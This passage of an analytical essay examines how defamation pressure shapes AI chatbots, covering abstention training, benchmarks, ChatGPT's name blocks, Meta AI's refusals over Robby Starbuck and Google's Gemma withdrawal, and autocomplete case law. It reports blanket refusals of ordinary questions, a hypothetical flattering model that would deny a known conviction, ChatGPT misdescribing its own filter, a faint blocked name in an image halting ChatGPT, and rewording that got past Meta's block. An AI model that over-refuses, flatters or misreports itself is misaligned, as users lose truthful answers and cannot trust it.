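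These calculations are too simple because they treat the chance of a successful claim as fixed. In *Walters*, OpenAI's work on reducing hallucination helped defeat the claim. Where courts reason like that, careful development reduces both the number of errors and the expected legal cost of each one that remains, so it makes sense for the system to answer more questions.

### Why the developer's threshold can be too high

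True information about people is often worth more to the public than to the company that provides it. A correct warning about a fraudulent builder may save a reader thousands of dollars and protect others the reader tells, but the developer still earns only a cent for the answer.

To continue with invented numbers, suppose that a true answer is worth a total of $0.10 to everyone who benefits, including the developer, and that a false accusation does an average of $0.50 of harm, which is also what the developer expects to pay. For society as a whole, *k* is then 5, so the system should answer when it is more than 83% likely to be right, whereas the developer's threshold is 98%.

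At 90% confidence, which falls between the two, 900 of every 1,000 answers are correct and 100 are false. The correct answers are worth $90 to the public and the false ones do $50 of harm, so answering leaves people $40 better off. But the developer earns $9 and pays $50, so it will keep the system silent. It does so even though it pays no more than the harm its mistakes cause, because it collects only a tenth of the value of the correct answers.

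Newspapers have a similar problem, and American courts created the actual malice rule partly to keep fear of damages from suppressing true reporting about public figures. The developer's threshold can also be too low, because many false accusations never lead to a claim. If the average harm in the example were $5 instead of $0.50, the public's threshold would also be 98%, and the developer's would happen to be right. Whether liability makes systems too cautious therefore depends on two quantities that nobody has measured well: how much true answers are worth to people who don't pay for them, and how much harm goes uncompensated.

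### Silence by knowledge and silence by topic

Two equally accurate systems can respond differently to the same legal pressure if only one can tell which of its answers are doubtful. For example, again with invented numbers, two systems might each get 90% of questions about criminal records right. The first can't separate doubtful answers from reliable ones, so every answer has the same 90% chance of being right. That is below the 98% threshold, so its developer does best to have it refuse the whole subject. The second can sort 1,000 questions into 500 on which it is 99% accurate and 500 on which it is 81% accurate. It answers only the first group, gets 495 right and 5 wrong, and makes a small profit even after paying $0.50 for each error.

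Models do seem to contain some information of this kind, both in the internal states that Henderson and colleagues described and elsewhere. Kalai and Vempala cite studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from the probabilities a model gave to words, or by asking it further questions. The two-answer check works on the same principle, since invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next.

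Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer is not enough to make it abstain when it should. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 frontier models of the time mathematics, medical and science questions and warned them that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% wrong. The four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is lower than a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored.

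Training on the penalty works better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles, with 1 point for a correct solution, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for errors. With deductions between 1 and 5 points, the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, and its errors fell from about 15% to under 2%. The instructions were the same for every puzzle and only the difficulty varied, so the model was abstaining based on what it knew. With a deduction of 20 points, it stopped answering altogether. The legal penalty in the worked example was 50. A stronger model might be confident enough to answer more questions under that penalty, but the experiment shows that a very heavy penalty can destroy the selectivity that a moderate one produces.

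*KARL* (2026), a study of the same kind of training on factual questions, traces this collapse to the early stages. A model that begins by getting most questions wrong soon scores higher by staying silent. Once it stops trying, it gets no feedback on which questions it could have learned to answer. This happened even with a deduction of 1 point. The method proposed in *KARL* therefore lets the model explore which questions it can answer before introducing abstention. The collapse may not always be permanent. With a deduction of 10, the puzzle model at one point abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but that rate later fell to about 10%.

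Even successful training gives up many correct answers. On competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues used a 10-point deduction to cut a model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. By subtraction, correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%, a loss of roughly three for each error avoided. That trade is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not if the harm and good are equal.

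Factual recall shows a similar pattern. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward based on evidence from retrieved documents. Afterwards, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, mainly on those it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but about 60% of those answers were still wrong. A developer facing a 98% threshold would have to make this model refuse all questions about people's crimes.

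### What current models do

Since late 2025, developers have had a prominent test that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. It covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so *k* is 1. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly.

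When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Models have probably improved more than this, because the new version of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy.

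The leaders reach similar scores in very different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score is 46, so it must get about 22% wrong and hold back on only about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gives no full answer to 37%. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly.

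These results are not close to what the liability example would require. When the models answer, Gemini 4 Carbon is right about 93% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 about 76%. With a penalty of 50 instead of 1, both would score far worse than a system that never answered. The comparison is harsh, because the questions are deliberately difficult and few wrong answers to them would defame anyone. Still, a developer that tuned its model to this benchmark would have the model answer whenever it was more than 50% confident, which would be reckless when the answer accuses someone of fraud.

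Other tests confirm that models with similar knowledge can differ a lot in how often they decline to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models about people, places and other entities. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama invented descriptions for 30% of them and Gemma for 58.7%, and nearly all of the difference came from Llama declining more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. The researchers considered this excessive and recommend that a model that declines should at least tell users where to find reliable information. For example, a chatbot asked about someone's convictions could point to the court's records.

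*Jais 3* (2026), a report on six models built mainly for Arabic, tested how models respond to factual questions they can't answer. Most of the open models in the comparison, and two of the three frontier models, guessed almost every time. All six Jais models mostly abstained, in both Arabic and English. The smallest did so as well as the largest, so a developer evidently doesn't need the biggest model to get this behaviour.

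The Jais developers had a practical reason to reduce confident errors, because a software agent that acts on a false belief does more damage than one that stops. Developers had commercial reasons to do this anyway, so the rise in benchmark scores since 2025 is weak evidence that lawsuits are working. It is also hard to tell from the scores why a model declined to answer. *AA-Omniscience* gives zero points both for an honest "I don't know" and for a refusal triggered by a forbidden topic, so a developer can lower a model's hallucination rate with either.

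## The cheaper responses: blocked names, refusals, filters and withdrawn products

A name block, which halts any answer containing a listed name, is about the easiest way to stop a false accusation, because nobody has to retrain the model or work out why it made the mistake. The best-documented blocks are OpenAI's in ChatGPT.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, that ChatGPT listed him among people found guilty in a bribery case. The case involved Note Printing Australia, an arm of the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said he had reported the bribes and was never charged, according to Fortune (2023). He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act.

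The dispute ended that April, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, as Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) recounts. By the middle of the year, ChatGPT was breaking off whenever Hood's name came up, probably because a name is much easier to filter than a false claim. The filter therefore also blocked true information about him, including the fact that he had exposed the bribery.

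Few people noticed until late November 2024, when Reddit users found that "David Mayer" had the same effect. ChatGPT would start a reply, stop partway, delete the text on the screen and show an error message, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same problem with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Other users found that it also happened with David Faber, a CNBC news anchor, and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert. The names broke the ChatGPT app in any context but caused no errors for developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API), so the models themselves could still produce the names.

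OpenAI first responded that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block in early December. In the New York Times article *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024), a spokesman said the company did not comment on individual cases.

Ars Technica presented the reason for the blocks as known. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that most of this was speculation, and for most of the six names the objection is fair:

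- **Hood** had threatened a defamation suit, and OpenAI had agreed to a filter.
- **Scorza** had written publicly about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete its data on him. Techdirt infers that the block was OpenAI's answer. If so, the cause was privacy law, not defamation.
- **Turley** had complained in print that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him, set on a trip to Alaska that never happened and supported by a Washington Post article that never existed. But he did not sue, and OpenAI never contacted him, according to Turley's own account, *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024).
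- **Zittrain** had not complained or asked for removal, and did not know why his name was on the list.
- **Faber** has no known dispute with OpenAI.
- **Mayer** could be any of many people. Users suspected the British environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, who denied any contact with the company, ZME Science reported. Others pointed to a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had used his name as an alias, which had disrupted his travel and his bank transactions for years. OpenAI would not say whether he had anything to do with the block.

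Ars Technica also tried "Mark Walters", the radio host who had sued OpenAI, and ChatGPT answered normally. So a lawsuit did not reliably lead to a block, and ChatGPT blocked the names of several people who hadn't sued. Hood's case is good evidence that legal pressure can produce a name block. The other five cases are weaker evidence, and the mention of a privacy tool suggests that some of them had nothing to do with defamation.

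The block affected everyone with the same name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The block also gave strangers a way to interfere with the system. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in faint lettering inside a picture of a math problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner might be able to keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

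Because the filter sits outside the model, the model has no reliable information about it. After OpenAI lifted the Mayer block, The New York Times asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to produce the name. ChatGPT replied that it didn't know and added, "Normally, I can mention any name", with an exception for harmful or private matters. The names Turley, Zittrain, Faber and Hood still triggered the error at that time, so the patch had led ChatGPT to make a false statement about itself.

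Once the name worked again, ChatGPT replied that "David Mayer" could refer to several people and asked which one the user meant, according to Entrepreneur. This is better than an accusation or an error message, and it would also have been a better response in the case of Ashley MacIsaac, whom Google's system confused with a man who shared his surname.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT still blocks any of the other five names in late 2026. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, returned to Turley's case in April 2025, but there is little public evidence after that.

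### Refusals, and ways around them

Developers can make a model refuse a whole subject, without a list of names, through training or through the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. In early 2025 users discovered that the hidden text for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed one employee and removed the instruction, according to p4sc4l's *Large language models demonstrably withhold, soften, or suppress true information*, an overview written by the AI model Claude. No lawsuit prompted the instruction, but a developer could use the same method to protect someone who sues.

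Meta's handling of Robby Starbuck, the activist who is now suing Google, shows how such a measure can fail. The details come from his complaint in *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), which was settled before any court tested it. Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Meta on 5 August 2024 about false claims by its chatbot, Meta AI, that he had taken part in the Capitol riot. Eighteen days later Meta's lawyer told them the company had made "enhancements" and considered the matter closed. In December Meta AI's answers still placed him at the riot.

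By April 2025, Meta AI was answering typed questions about Starbuck with "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now." He then asked, without using his name, who was credited with changing diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. Meta AI named him, and its next answer repeated the riot claim. Since that answer contained his full name, Meta was probably checking users' questions and not the chatbot's answers. ChatGPT's filter, which stopped replies halfway, would have caught that answer.

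The block also didn't cover Meta AI's voice feature, which generated further claims that Starbuck had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct and that he had promoted Holocaust denial. When he asked whether he was fit to be around children, it suggested that the authorities consider removing his parental rights. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologized publicly, saying the fix "didn't address the underlying problem" (Parvini, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*, 2025).

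Starbuck also objected to the refusal itself, because people might wonder what he had done to get banned from a chatbot. Nobody has measured how often users react that way, but the worry is reasonable for someone who is already the subject of a false rumour.

Meta's competitors handled the claim better, according to Starbuck's complaint. When a user asked ChatGPT and Grok about the riot, both searched public sources, found no evidence that he was there, and traced the claim to Meta AI's error. This may work only for well-known people. Starbuck had publicly denied the story, and a search would find much less about a private person. After the settlement, he predicted that his work with Meta on AI training "could become an industry standard", according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. If that work changed the training, the settlement achieved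 more than the block, but his prediction isn't evidence that the training changed.

It is hard to tell how many refusals to answer questions about people are due to fear of defamation suits. OpenAI publicly cited privacy, which is a separate legal duty and often a good reason to decline. Volokh reports in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that in 2023 he searched OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4, which describes the model's safety protections in detail, and found no reference to libel, defamation or reputation. A published refusal rate for questions about named people would help, especially if it separated questions the model could have answered from those it couldn't. The closest figures come from *KGHaluBench*, but its questions covered places and other things as well as people.

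### Filters that look for an accusation

An output filter can be narrower than a name block. Volokh's list of known false assertions, for example, would let a chatbot discuss Hood but stop it from calling him a convict. It would not stop the chatbot from making up new falsehoods.

Volokh has also proposed a check that doesn't depend on complaints. He asked GPT-4 for ten American law professors who had been convicted of crimes. He got two names, one with only allegations of plagiarism. When he asked for more about the allegations, the reply apologized and withdrew them. He suggests that the system should run this kind of follow-up query automatically whenever a draft answer seems to accuse somebody of misconduct, before the user sees anything.

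This is closer to a repair than a patch, since it would protect people who have never heard of the problem. It would also make each such answer slower and more expensive, and would miss errors that the model repeats consistently. Volokh also suggests removing quotation marks from the output, because in many of his tests most of the quotations were wrong. This would make an invented accusation look less authentic, but would not remove it.

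### Saying only good things

No company discussed here is known to have responded to a lawsuit by building the all-positive model that Henderson and colleagues warn about. Such a model would attract few defamation claims but would mislead users more than a refusal does.

Suppose a model has correctly learned in training that a teacher was convicted of assault, and a parent asks about him. If the model refuses to answer, the parent at least knows to look elsewhere. If it describes his teaching awards and omits the conviction, every sentence may be true, but the parent will still believe that nothing is wrong. If the parent asks directly about convictions, a model tuned to be positive might say he has none, which contradicts what it internally represents as true. Unlike a refusal, which only withholds information, that answer is dishonest in the strict sense.

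If the training rewards a favourable tone, it can also teach the model to make up compliments, because an invented award scores as well as a real one. Nobody is likely to sue over false praise, and the developer would hear few complaints about it.

Henderson and colleagues write that users would lose, for example, lessons about painful parts of history and truthful information about a sexual predator. They also cite a 1997 California decision that held a school district liable for negligently vouching for a principal who was a predator. Undeserved praise can therefore carry legal risk too, although it is unclear whether a court would treat a chatbot's answer like a former employer's reference.

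### Google's withdrawal of Gemma

A developer can also withdraw a product. Gemma is a family of Google models that anyone can download and run. Until the end of October 2025, people could also try them in AI Studio, Google's website for developers.

At a Senate hearing on 29 October, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, raised a story Gemma had invented, in which Starbuck was accused of child rape and she publicly defended him. Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive the next day. Gemma had also generated links to fake news articles when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. She published the letter on 31 October, and Google announced late that day that it was pulling Gemma from AI Studio. Google was vague about the reason, but the timing points to the letter, as Whitwam noted in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*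 (2025). Blackburn had called the output defamatory but had not sued.

Google's reply is known only through an account from Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025). According to that account, Google described hallucinations as unavoidable in all large language models, distinguished models for developers from consumer products, and considered the removal sufficient. Blackburn correctly answered that Gemma had more than 200 million downloads and that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. The withdrawal removed one way to use Gemma, probably the easiest for a casual user, but did not affect existing copies.

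She also argued that the error was avoidable, because Google's main model, Gemini, did not produce the accusation when given the same question. One question isn't enough to establish why, since Gemini may have had more information, looked the answer up, declined to answer, or been blocked by a filter. But it is also too strong to call the error unavoidable, because the Jais developers showed that even small models can learn to abstain. She demanded that Google shut its models down completely until it could control them, which would stop all their output, including the false statements.

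The Gemma family was back in AI Studio within about five months. Google's *Gemma 4* announced a new generation, with two versions available there. The Next Web (2026) covered the release on 2 April and reported more than 400 million total Gemma downloads. The return doesn't show whether Google had fixed the problem. But because Gemma's weights are open, anyone who kept the old model can ask it and the new one the same questions and compare the answers, which is impossible with a system that the developer changes on its own servers.

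### Recognizing each response from outside

Developers seldom announce which measure they have used, but each tends to leave signs that a patient user can find.

| Response | Where it sits, and its cost | What it stops | What it lets through | Signs from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name block | A rule outside the model; very cheap | Any text with the name, true or false | Descriptions that avoid the name; other products that use the same model | The same abrupt error in every context; normal answers through the API |
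| Refusal | Training or hidden instructions; cheap to moderate | Answers on a topic or person | Reworded questions, role-play | A polite reply that changes with the wording and may cover similar people |
| Filter for a claim | A program that checks finished text; moderate | Known false statements | Paraphrases, new inventions | An otherwise normal answer; the claim returns in other words |
| Positive slant | Training; moderate | Criticism, true or false | Flattering falsehoods | Documented achievements appear, equally documented convictions don't |
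| Withdrawal | Access to the product; the lost use of it | All output through that route | Downloaded copies, other routes | The product or feature disappears |

Harmless requests are the most useful test for distinguishing name blocks, refusals and abstentions. If a chatbot can't alphabetize a list containing someone's name, the cause is almost certainly a name block, because no sensible rule about criminal accusations would cover sorting names. If it sorts the list but won't discuss the person's well-documented job, it is probably refusing questions about the person. A model that abstains would describe the job but answer "I don't know" when asked about convictions.

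These responses can look alike. Meta AI's apology looked like a refusal, but a check for Starbuck's name in the question could have triggered it. Answers also vary between attempts, so a tester should repeat each question several times before drawing a conclusion.

### When a quick fix is reasonable

The best argument for these measures is that they are quick. Google pulled Gemma on the day Blackburn's letter came out, and OpenAI met Hood's 28-day deadline. Finding out why a model invents criminal convictions, retraining it and checking the result could take much longer, and new users would see the false accusation in the meantime.

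A name block is also more reliable than retraining. A retrained model may still repeat the old accusation once in several thousand answers, while a filter that matches the exact name works every time the name appears. The corrected summary in the Munich case came with no guarantee that the error would not return. An elected official like Hood is better off missing from one chatbot than having voters read there that he went to prison.

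These are good arguments for a temporary measure, but the ChatGPT blocks lasted a long time. The block on Hood's name lasted from 2023 until at least December 2024, and Turley's had been in place for more than a year when he wrote about it. Techdirt called such blocks possibly the least costly way to avoid nuisance legal threats, but not a sustainable one. If a block works, the complaints stop, so the developer has little reason to repair the model.

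A developer could make a stopgap name block more honest with little effort. It could tell users that it is deliberately withholding answers about the name, so that they don't mistake the silence for a technical fault or a sign of guilt, and it could set a date for reviewing the block. It should also be wary of dishonest complaints. Henderson and colleagues warn that people could use an unsupported claim of defamation to get truthful information removed. A name block would make this easy, since a fraudster who complained about one invented detail would get his real convictions hidden as well. The developer could also ask the person concerned whether they want a block, which neither Turley nor Zittrain had requested.

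## What search engines did after autocomplete rulings

The chatbot name blocks are only a few years old, so it is too early to know whether real repairs will follow. Google's autocomplete, which suggests search terms as the user types, is an older precedent. By 2010 it was adding words like "fraud" to the names of people who denied any wrongdoing. Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued because it suggested "escort" and "red light district" after her name, according to DW's *Google don't complete* (2013). Google lost some of these cases and removed a number of suggestions.

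### How a search box came to accuse people

Google added autocomplete to its German search engine in April 2009. It showed suggestions as the user typed and changed them with every letter. An algorithm chose them partly by counting other users' searches, so the words people most often typed with a name were the most likely to appear after it. By 2014 Google also named the content of indexed websites as a factor, according to LHR, a German law firm that had taken the company to court.

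How often people search for a claim doesn't show whether it is true. When a rumour spreads that a businessman is a fraudster, people search for his name with "fraud" to check, and their searches raise the count even if they conclude that the rumour is false. A lawsuit can also affect the predictions. The High Court of Australia's *Trkulja v Google LLC* (2018) lists the predictions for Milorad Trkulja, a Melbourne man. They included "milorad trkulja criminal", but also "milorad trkulja google" and "milorad trkulja lawyer", presumably because people were looking up his defamation suits.

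### The German ruling of May 2013

The most influential case was brought by a company selling food supplements and cosmetics and by its founder, identified in the published judgment as R.S. In May 2010 he found that Google was suggesting "Scientology" and "Betrug", the German word for fraud, after his name. He said he had no connection to either and that no search result showed one.

An appeal court in Cologne rejected the claim. It reasoned that a suggestion meant only that other people had searched for those words together, or that the words appeared on linked pages, which was true. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), overturned that decision on 14 May 2013 in *Google "Autocomplete"* (VI ZR 269/12). The BGH reasoned that because suggestions often prove helpful, users expect the added word to have something to do with the person. "R.S. fraud" therefore meant that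 R.S. had some real connection with fraud. The court also treated the statement as Google's own, because Google's program had analysed the searches and joined the words. Google therefore could not rely on the protection that German law gives to companies that merely store or transmit other people's content.

The judges then limited Google's duties. Developing the software was a lawful business, so they could fault Google only for failing to take adequate precautions. Having to check every suggestion in advance would make the feature impossible, or at least unreasonably difficult, to run. A preventive filter might be necessary and workable for child pornography, they thought, but no filter could catch every attack on someone's reputation. Google therefore had to check a suggestion only once it knew of a violation. If someone pointed out a real one, Google had to prevent such violations in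 future.

In the earlier arithmetic, the penalty for a false suggestion stayed near zero until the first complaint and then rose sharply. Under that rule, the cheapest policy is to suggest whatever is popular and delete whatever draws a valid complaint. The German broadcaster DW reported that Google did not have to alter its software.

The court had a decent reason for being lenient. "Fraud" is a useful suggestion after the name of an actual fraudster, and a filter that removed it from every name would have hidden true associations along with false ones. But R.S.'s complaint about the search results suggests a compromise. Google could have checked whether any page in its index supported an accusation before suggesting it, though the BGH did not require this.

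The ruling also can't have caused the suggestions to disappear, because that happened three years earlier. R.S. obtained an interim order on 12 May 2010. It reached Google's contact in Germany on 27 May, and the two suggestions then stopped appearing. Google refused to accept the order as final, so the parties kept litigating over a permanent ban, legal costs and compensation. The BGH sent the case back to the appeal court in Cologne, which followed the BGH's ruling in April 2014, according to LHR.

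### Courts elsewhere disagreed about whose words these were

Five weeks after the German ruling, France's highest court took almost the opposite view of the same feature. When users typed "lyonnaise de g" into Google, the third suggestion was "lyonnaise de garantie escroc". Lyonnaise de garantie is a company, and "escroc" means crook. In December 2011 the Paris appeal court had ordered Google to remove the phrase and pay one euro in damages. It found little support for the accusation, because the only dispute in the linked texts involved a different company, Omnium, and the other texts were anonymous comments that offered no evidence.

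The Cour de cassation (2013) quashed that judgment on 19 June and sent the case to another appeal court, in Versailles. It described autocomplete as purely automatic and its results as random, so Google did not intend to express the words or give them a meaning of their own. The French and German rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the French company had sued for public insult under an 1881 press law, while a German injunction requires no fault. Still, the French approach would give a developer little legal reason to do anything, even delete a suggestion after a complaint.

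Google also won a case in Italy in March 2013 and lost one in Japan the following month, according to Dispute Resolution Germany's *Federal Supreme Court* (2013). Appeals could have changed either result.

In Hong Kong, Google's suggestions paired the name of the entertainment tycoon Albert Yeung with "triad member". In August 2014, Judge Marlene Ng refused to stop his libel suit. The South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong tycoon can sue Google over 'autocomplete' search suggestions, court rules* quotes her doubting that Google was a neutral tool, because the suggestions were "distilled pursuant to artificial intelligence set up by Google Inc themselves". But she found only a "good arguable case", which is far short of liability. Google asked for permission to appeal, complaining that the decision made it a victim of its own success in improving its search results, and that the only known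 readers of the suggestions were people Yeung had sent to look for them. In the Hong Kong Court of First Instance's *Dr Yeung, Sau Shing Albert v Google Inc* (2014), Ng accepted that a higher court should give guidance on when judges should halt an expensive libel suit because too little is at stake.

Australian courts have gone furthest against Google, though mainly over search results. After Janice Duffy complained online about psychics she had consulted, posts attacking her appeared on the website Ripoff Report. Google displayed extracts from them when people searched for her name, and autocomplete offered "janice duffy psychic stalker". She asked Google to remove the material she considered defamatory, and it declined. A South Australian judge awarded her A$100,000 in 2015, and the state's appeal court upheld the award in October 2017. Google argued that it never meant to publish the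 extracts, but the chief justice replied that "it intended its search engine to do what it programmed it to do" (Tomlinson, 2017, *Case Law, Australia*). The French judges had excused Google because the process was automatic, whereas the Australian court thought automation was how Google carried out its intention. However, Google became liable only after Duffy had notified it.

Whether Duffy won on autocomplete itself is less clear. DWW's *Automation no autocomplete defence*, a law firm's summary of the 2015 decision, says Google was liable for the autocomplete predictions too. But the High Court of Australia later noted that another court had relied on the trial judge's findings about Duffy's predictions to conclude that Trkulja's could not be defamatory. That would make little sense if the judge had found hers defamatory. The damages are therefore safer evidence about liability for search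 results than for predictions.

In June 2018, the High Court reinstated Trkulja's claim. The judges held that predictions like "michael trkulja criminal" could convey that he was a criminal. They did not decide whether Google was liable, and they expected that such cases might turn on the defence of innocent dissemination, which protects a distributor that neither knew nor should have known what it was spreading. A complaint can remove that defence, so Australian law may have much the same effect as the German ruling.

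### What Google changed, and what came back

Legal action is most clearly linked to a change in R.S.'s case, where the suggestions disappeared after the interim order. The link is nearly as clear in Trkulja's case. He won an earlier defamation suit against Google in November 2012 and wrote to the company about three weeks later with new complaints. On 16 January 2013 Google replied that it had blocked certain predictions about him on google.com.au, without admitting that it had to. It refused to remove pictures of him that appeared among those of convicted criminals in image searches. Trkulja asked the court to make Google permanently block searches for both versions of his name, which would have been a broader measure than any of the ChatGPT name blocks.

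By December 2011, Google was also excluding whole categories of suggestions, namely pornographic, violent and hateful ones. The Paris appeal court cited this as proof that Google could sort suggestions before showing them. The rulings of 2013 cannot have caused these exclusions, and a company has obvious commercial reasons to keep pornography out of its search box. Google evidently did not exclude accusations of crime in the same way, because "escroc" ("crook") still appeared. Unlike a pornographic term, such an accusation may be true or false depending on the company it describes.

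Even a short phrase could be hard to remove completely. LHR describes a Cologne case in which Google had responded to a businessman's requests by changing the suggestions for certain searches. "Fraud" and "suspected fraud" no longer appeared straight away, but they came back as soon as the user typed "b", the first letter of "Betrug" (fraud), after the first search word. On 26 November 2014 the regional court banned both suggestions in an interim order, with a fine of up to €250,000 for a breach.

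In France, a suggestion came back through another feature. On 1 December 2009 an estate agency found that Google was adding "arnaque", meaning scam, to its name. By 26 February 2010 the word had gone, for reasons that are not clear. On 25 March it was back under "related searches", which had replaced the old suggestion service. The agency filed a criminal complaint in June, but French law allows only three months from first publication for such claims, so the agency was in time only if the word's return counted as a new publication. The Cour de cassation ruled in January 2017 that it did not, because an automatic process had put the words together again without Google meaning to repeat them, according to *Prescription des infractions de presse sur Internet*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. A company in Google's position would have had no legal reason to carry a deletion over to its next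 product.

Australian law has since moved the other way. According to *Search engine liability for defamation* (Sookman, 2023), a court held in Duffy's second case that a search engine can be liable if it has no automatic "notice and stay down" process to keep removed material from returning. That case concerned search results, but the estate agency in France needed this kind of protection.

All the removals that followed a complaint or a court order concerned particular people or companies. Francis Fong, the chairman of a Hong Kong marketing association, argued after the Yeung decision that a ruling for one person should bind the search engine only for that person. This limit keeps a single court order from reducing what everyone else can find, but the next person who is the subject of a false suggestion still has to discover it, complain and perhaps sue.

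Court cases show the effects of these rulings unevenly, because people sue over suggestions that appear and almost never over ones that are missing. If a convicted fraudster persuaded Google to delete "fraud" from the suggestions for his name, the deletion would not appear in the law reports. To find out how often that happens, a tester would have to search for a sample of people with well-documented convictions and compare the suggestions with those for people without convictions.

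### The word "scam" in Munich

In the 2026 Munich case over AI summaries, LG München I noted that Google did not dispute that autocomplete had suggested "Betrugsmasche" (scam) after the name of the publishers' online shop. Thirteen years after the BGH's ruling, autocomplete was still linking a business to fraud, even though, as far as the court could tell, the business had no connection with the dubious companies in question.

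This example fits a rule that gives Google a reason to remove the suggestions people complain about, but not to look for others like them. It doesn't show that Google broke the BGH's rule, because the publishers' recorded complaint was about the AI summary, and Google had no duty to check the suggestion without a complaint about it. The suggestion may also have reflected real searches by customers who were unhappy with the shop or had confused it with another company. One example also can't show how common such suggestions are.

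The suggestion also did more harm in 2026 than it could have in 2013. If R.S. was right, customers who clicked on "fraud" would have found nothing to support it. People who followed the suggestion in the Munich case got an AI summary that confirmed it. The judges treated the suggestion as part of a question and the summary as Google's answer, so their injunction covers only the summary. Google has said it will appeal, according to UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney.

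### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

The biggest difference between autocomplete and a chatbot is the number of possible outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google shows ten suggestions after a person's full name and ten more for each of the 26 letters the user might type next. That makes 270 short phrases, which one employee could read in less than an hour. "Betrug" after "b" would have been among them. Now suppose that a chatbot's false accusation has six parts, and the model can word each in ten ways. The accusation then has a million versions, not counting other languages or new details, which is far too many to delete one by one.

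A language model can also turn a loose association into a more specific falsehood. UTS describes a 2025 error in which Google's AI summary identified a graphic designer as the alleged murderer in a historical child murder. The designer had illustrated a Sydney Morning Herald story about the case, and the newspaper had credited the illustration. Google quickly corrected the summary. Autocomplete might have put the designer's name next to the word "murder", but it could not have produced a sentence assigning the crime to the wrong person.

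In other respects, autocomplete was harder to make honest. A suggestion of two or three words has no room for "this is an unconfirmed rumour" or "this concerns another company with a similar name", so Google could only show it or hide it. An AI summary has room for both, as the corrected one in Munich showed. Google's hiding of autocomplete suggestions is therefore not evidence that companies under legal pressure always prefer silence to a truthful answer.

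Hiding a suggestion also does the public little harm. Anyone who wonders whether R.S. committed fraud can still add "fraud" to the search and get the same results, but a chatbot's refusal withholds the answer itself. Deleting on request may therefore have been tolerable for search suggestions and still be a poor model for chatbots.

These differences affect the incentive to fix the cause. Deleting a suggestion was so easy that Google could treat every complaint separately for years. A developer that has to block the same accusation in many different wordings may find it less work to make the system check its claims against their sources. But the developer has less reason to do so if it can block the person's name, because each complaint then takes about as little work as it did in autocomplete.

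## Telling calibrated doubt from uniform hedging

A developer worried about lawsuits can train its model to express doubt where the model is likely to be wrong, or it can attach the same caution to everything, which is easier. The difference appears only across many statements, because a single one, such as "he may have a fraud conviction", reads the same in both cases.

### Scoring a model's doubt

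A tester can measure the difference in four steps:

1. Ask the model about many people whose records are easy to check, including obscure people and people with real convictions. Split each answer into separate factual claims.
2. Record how confident the wording of each claim sounds, as a probability.
3. Check each claim against court records or other reliable sources, ideally without seeing the confidence recorded for it.
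4. Compare the confidence with the results.

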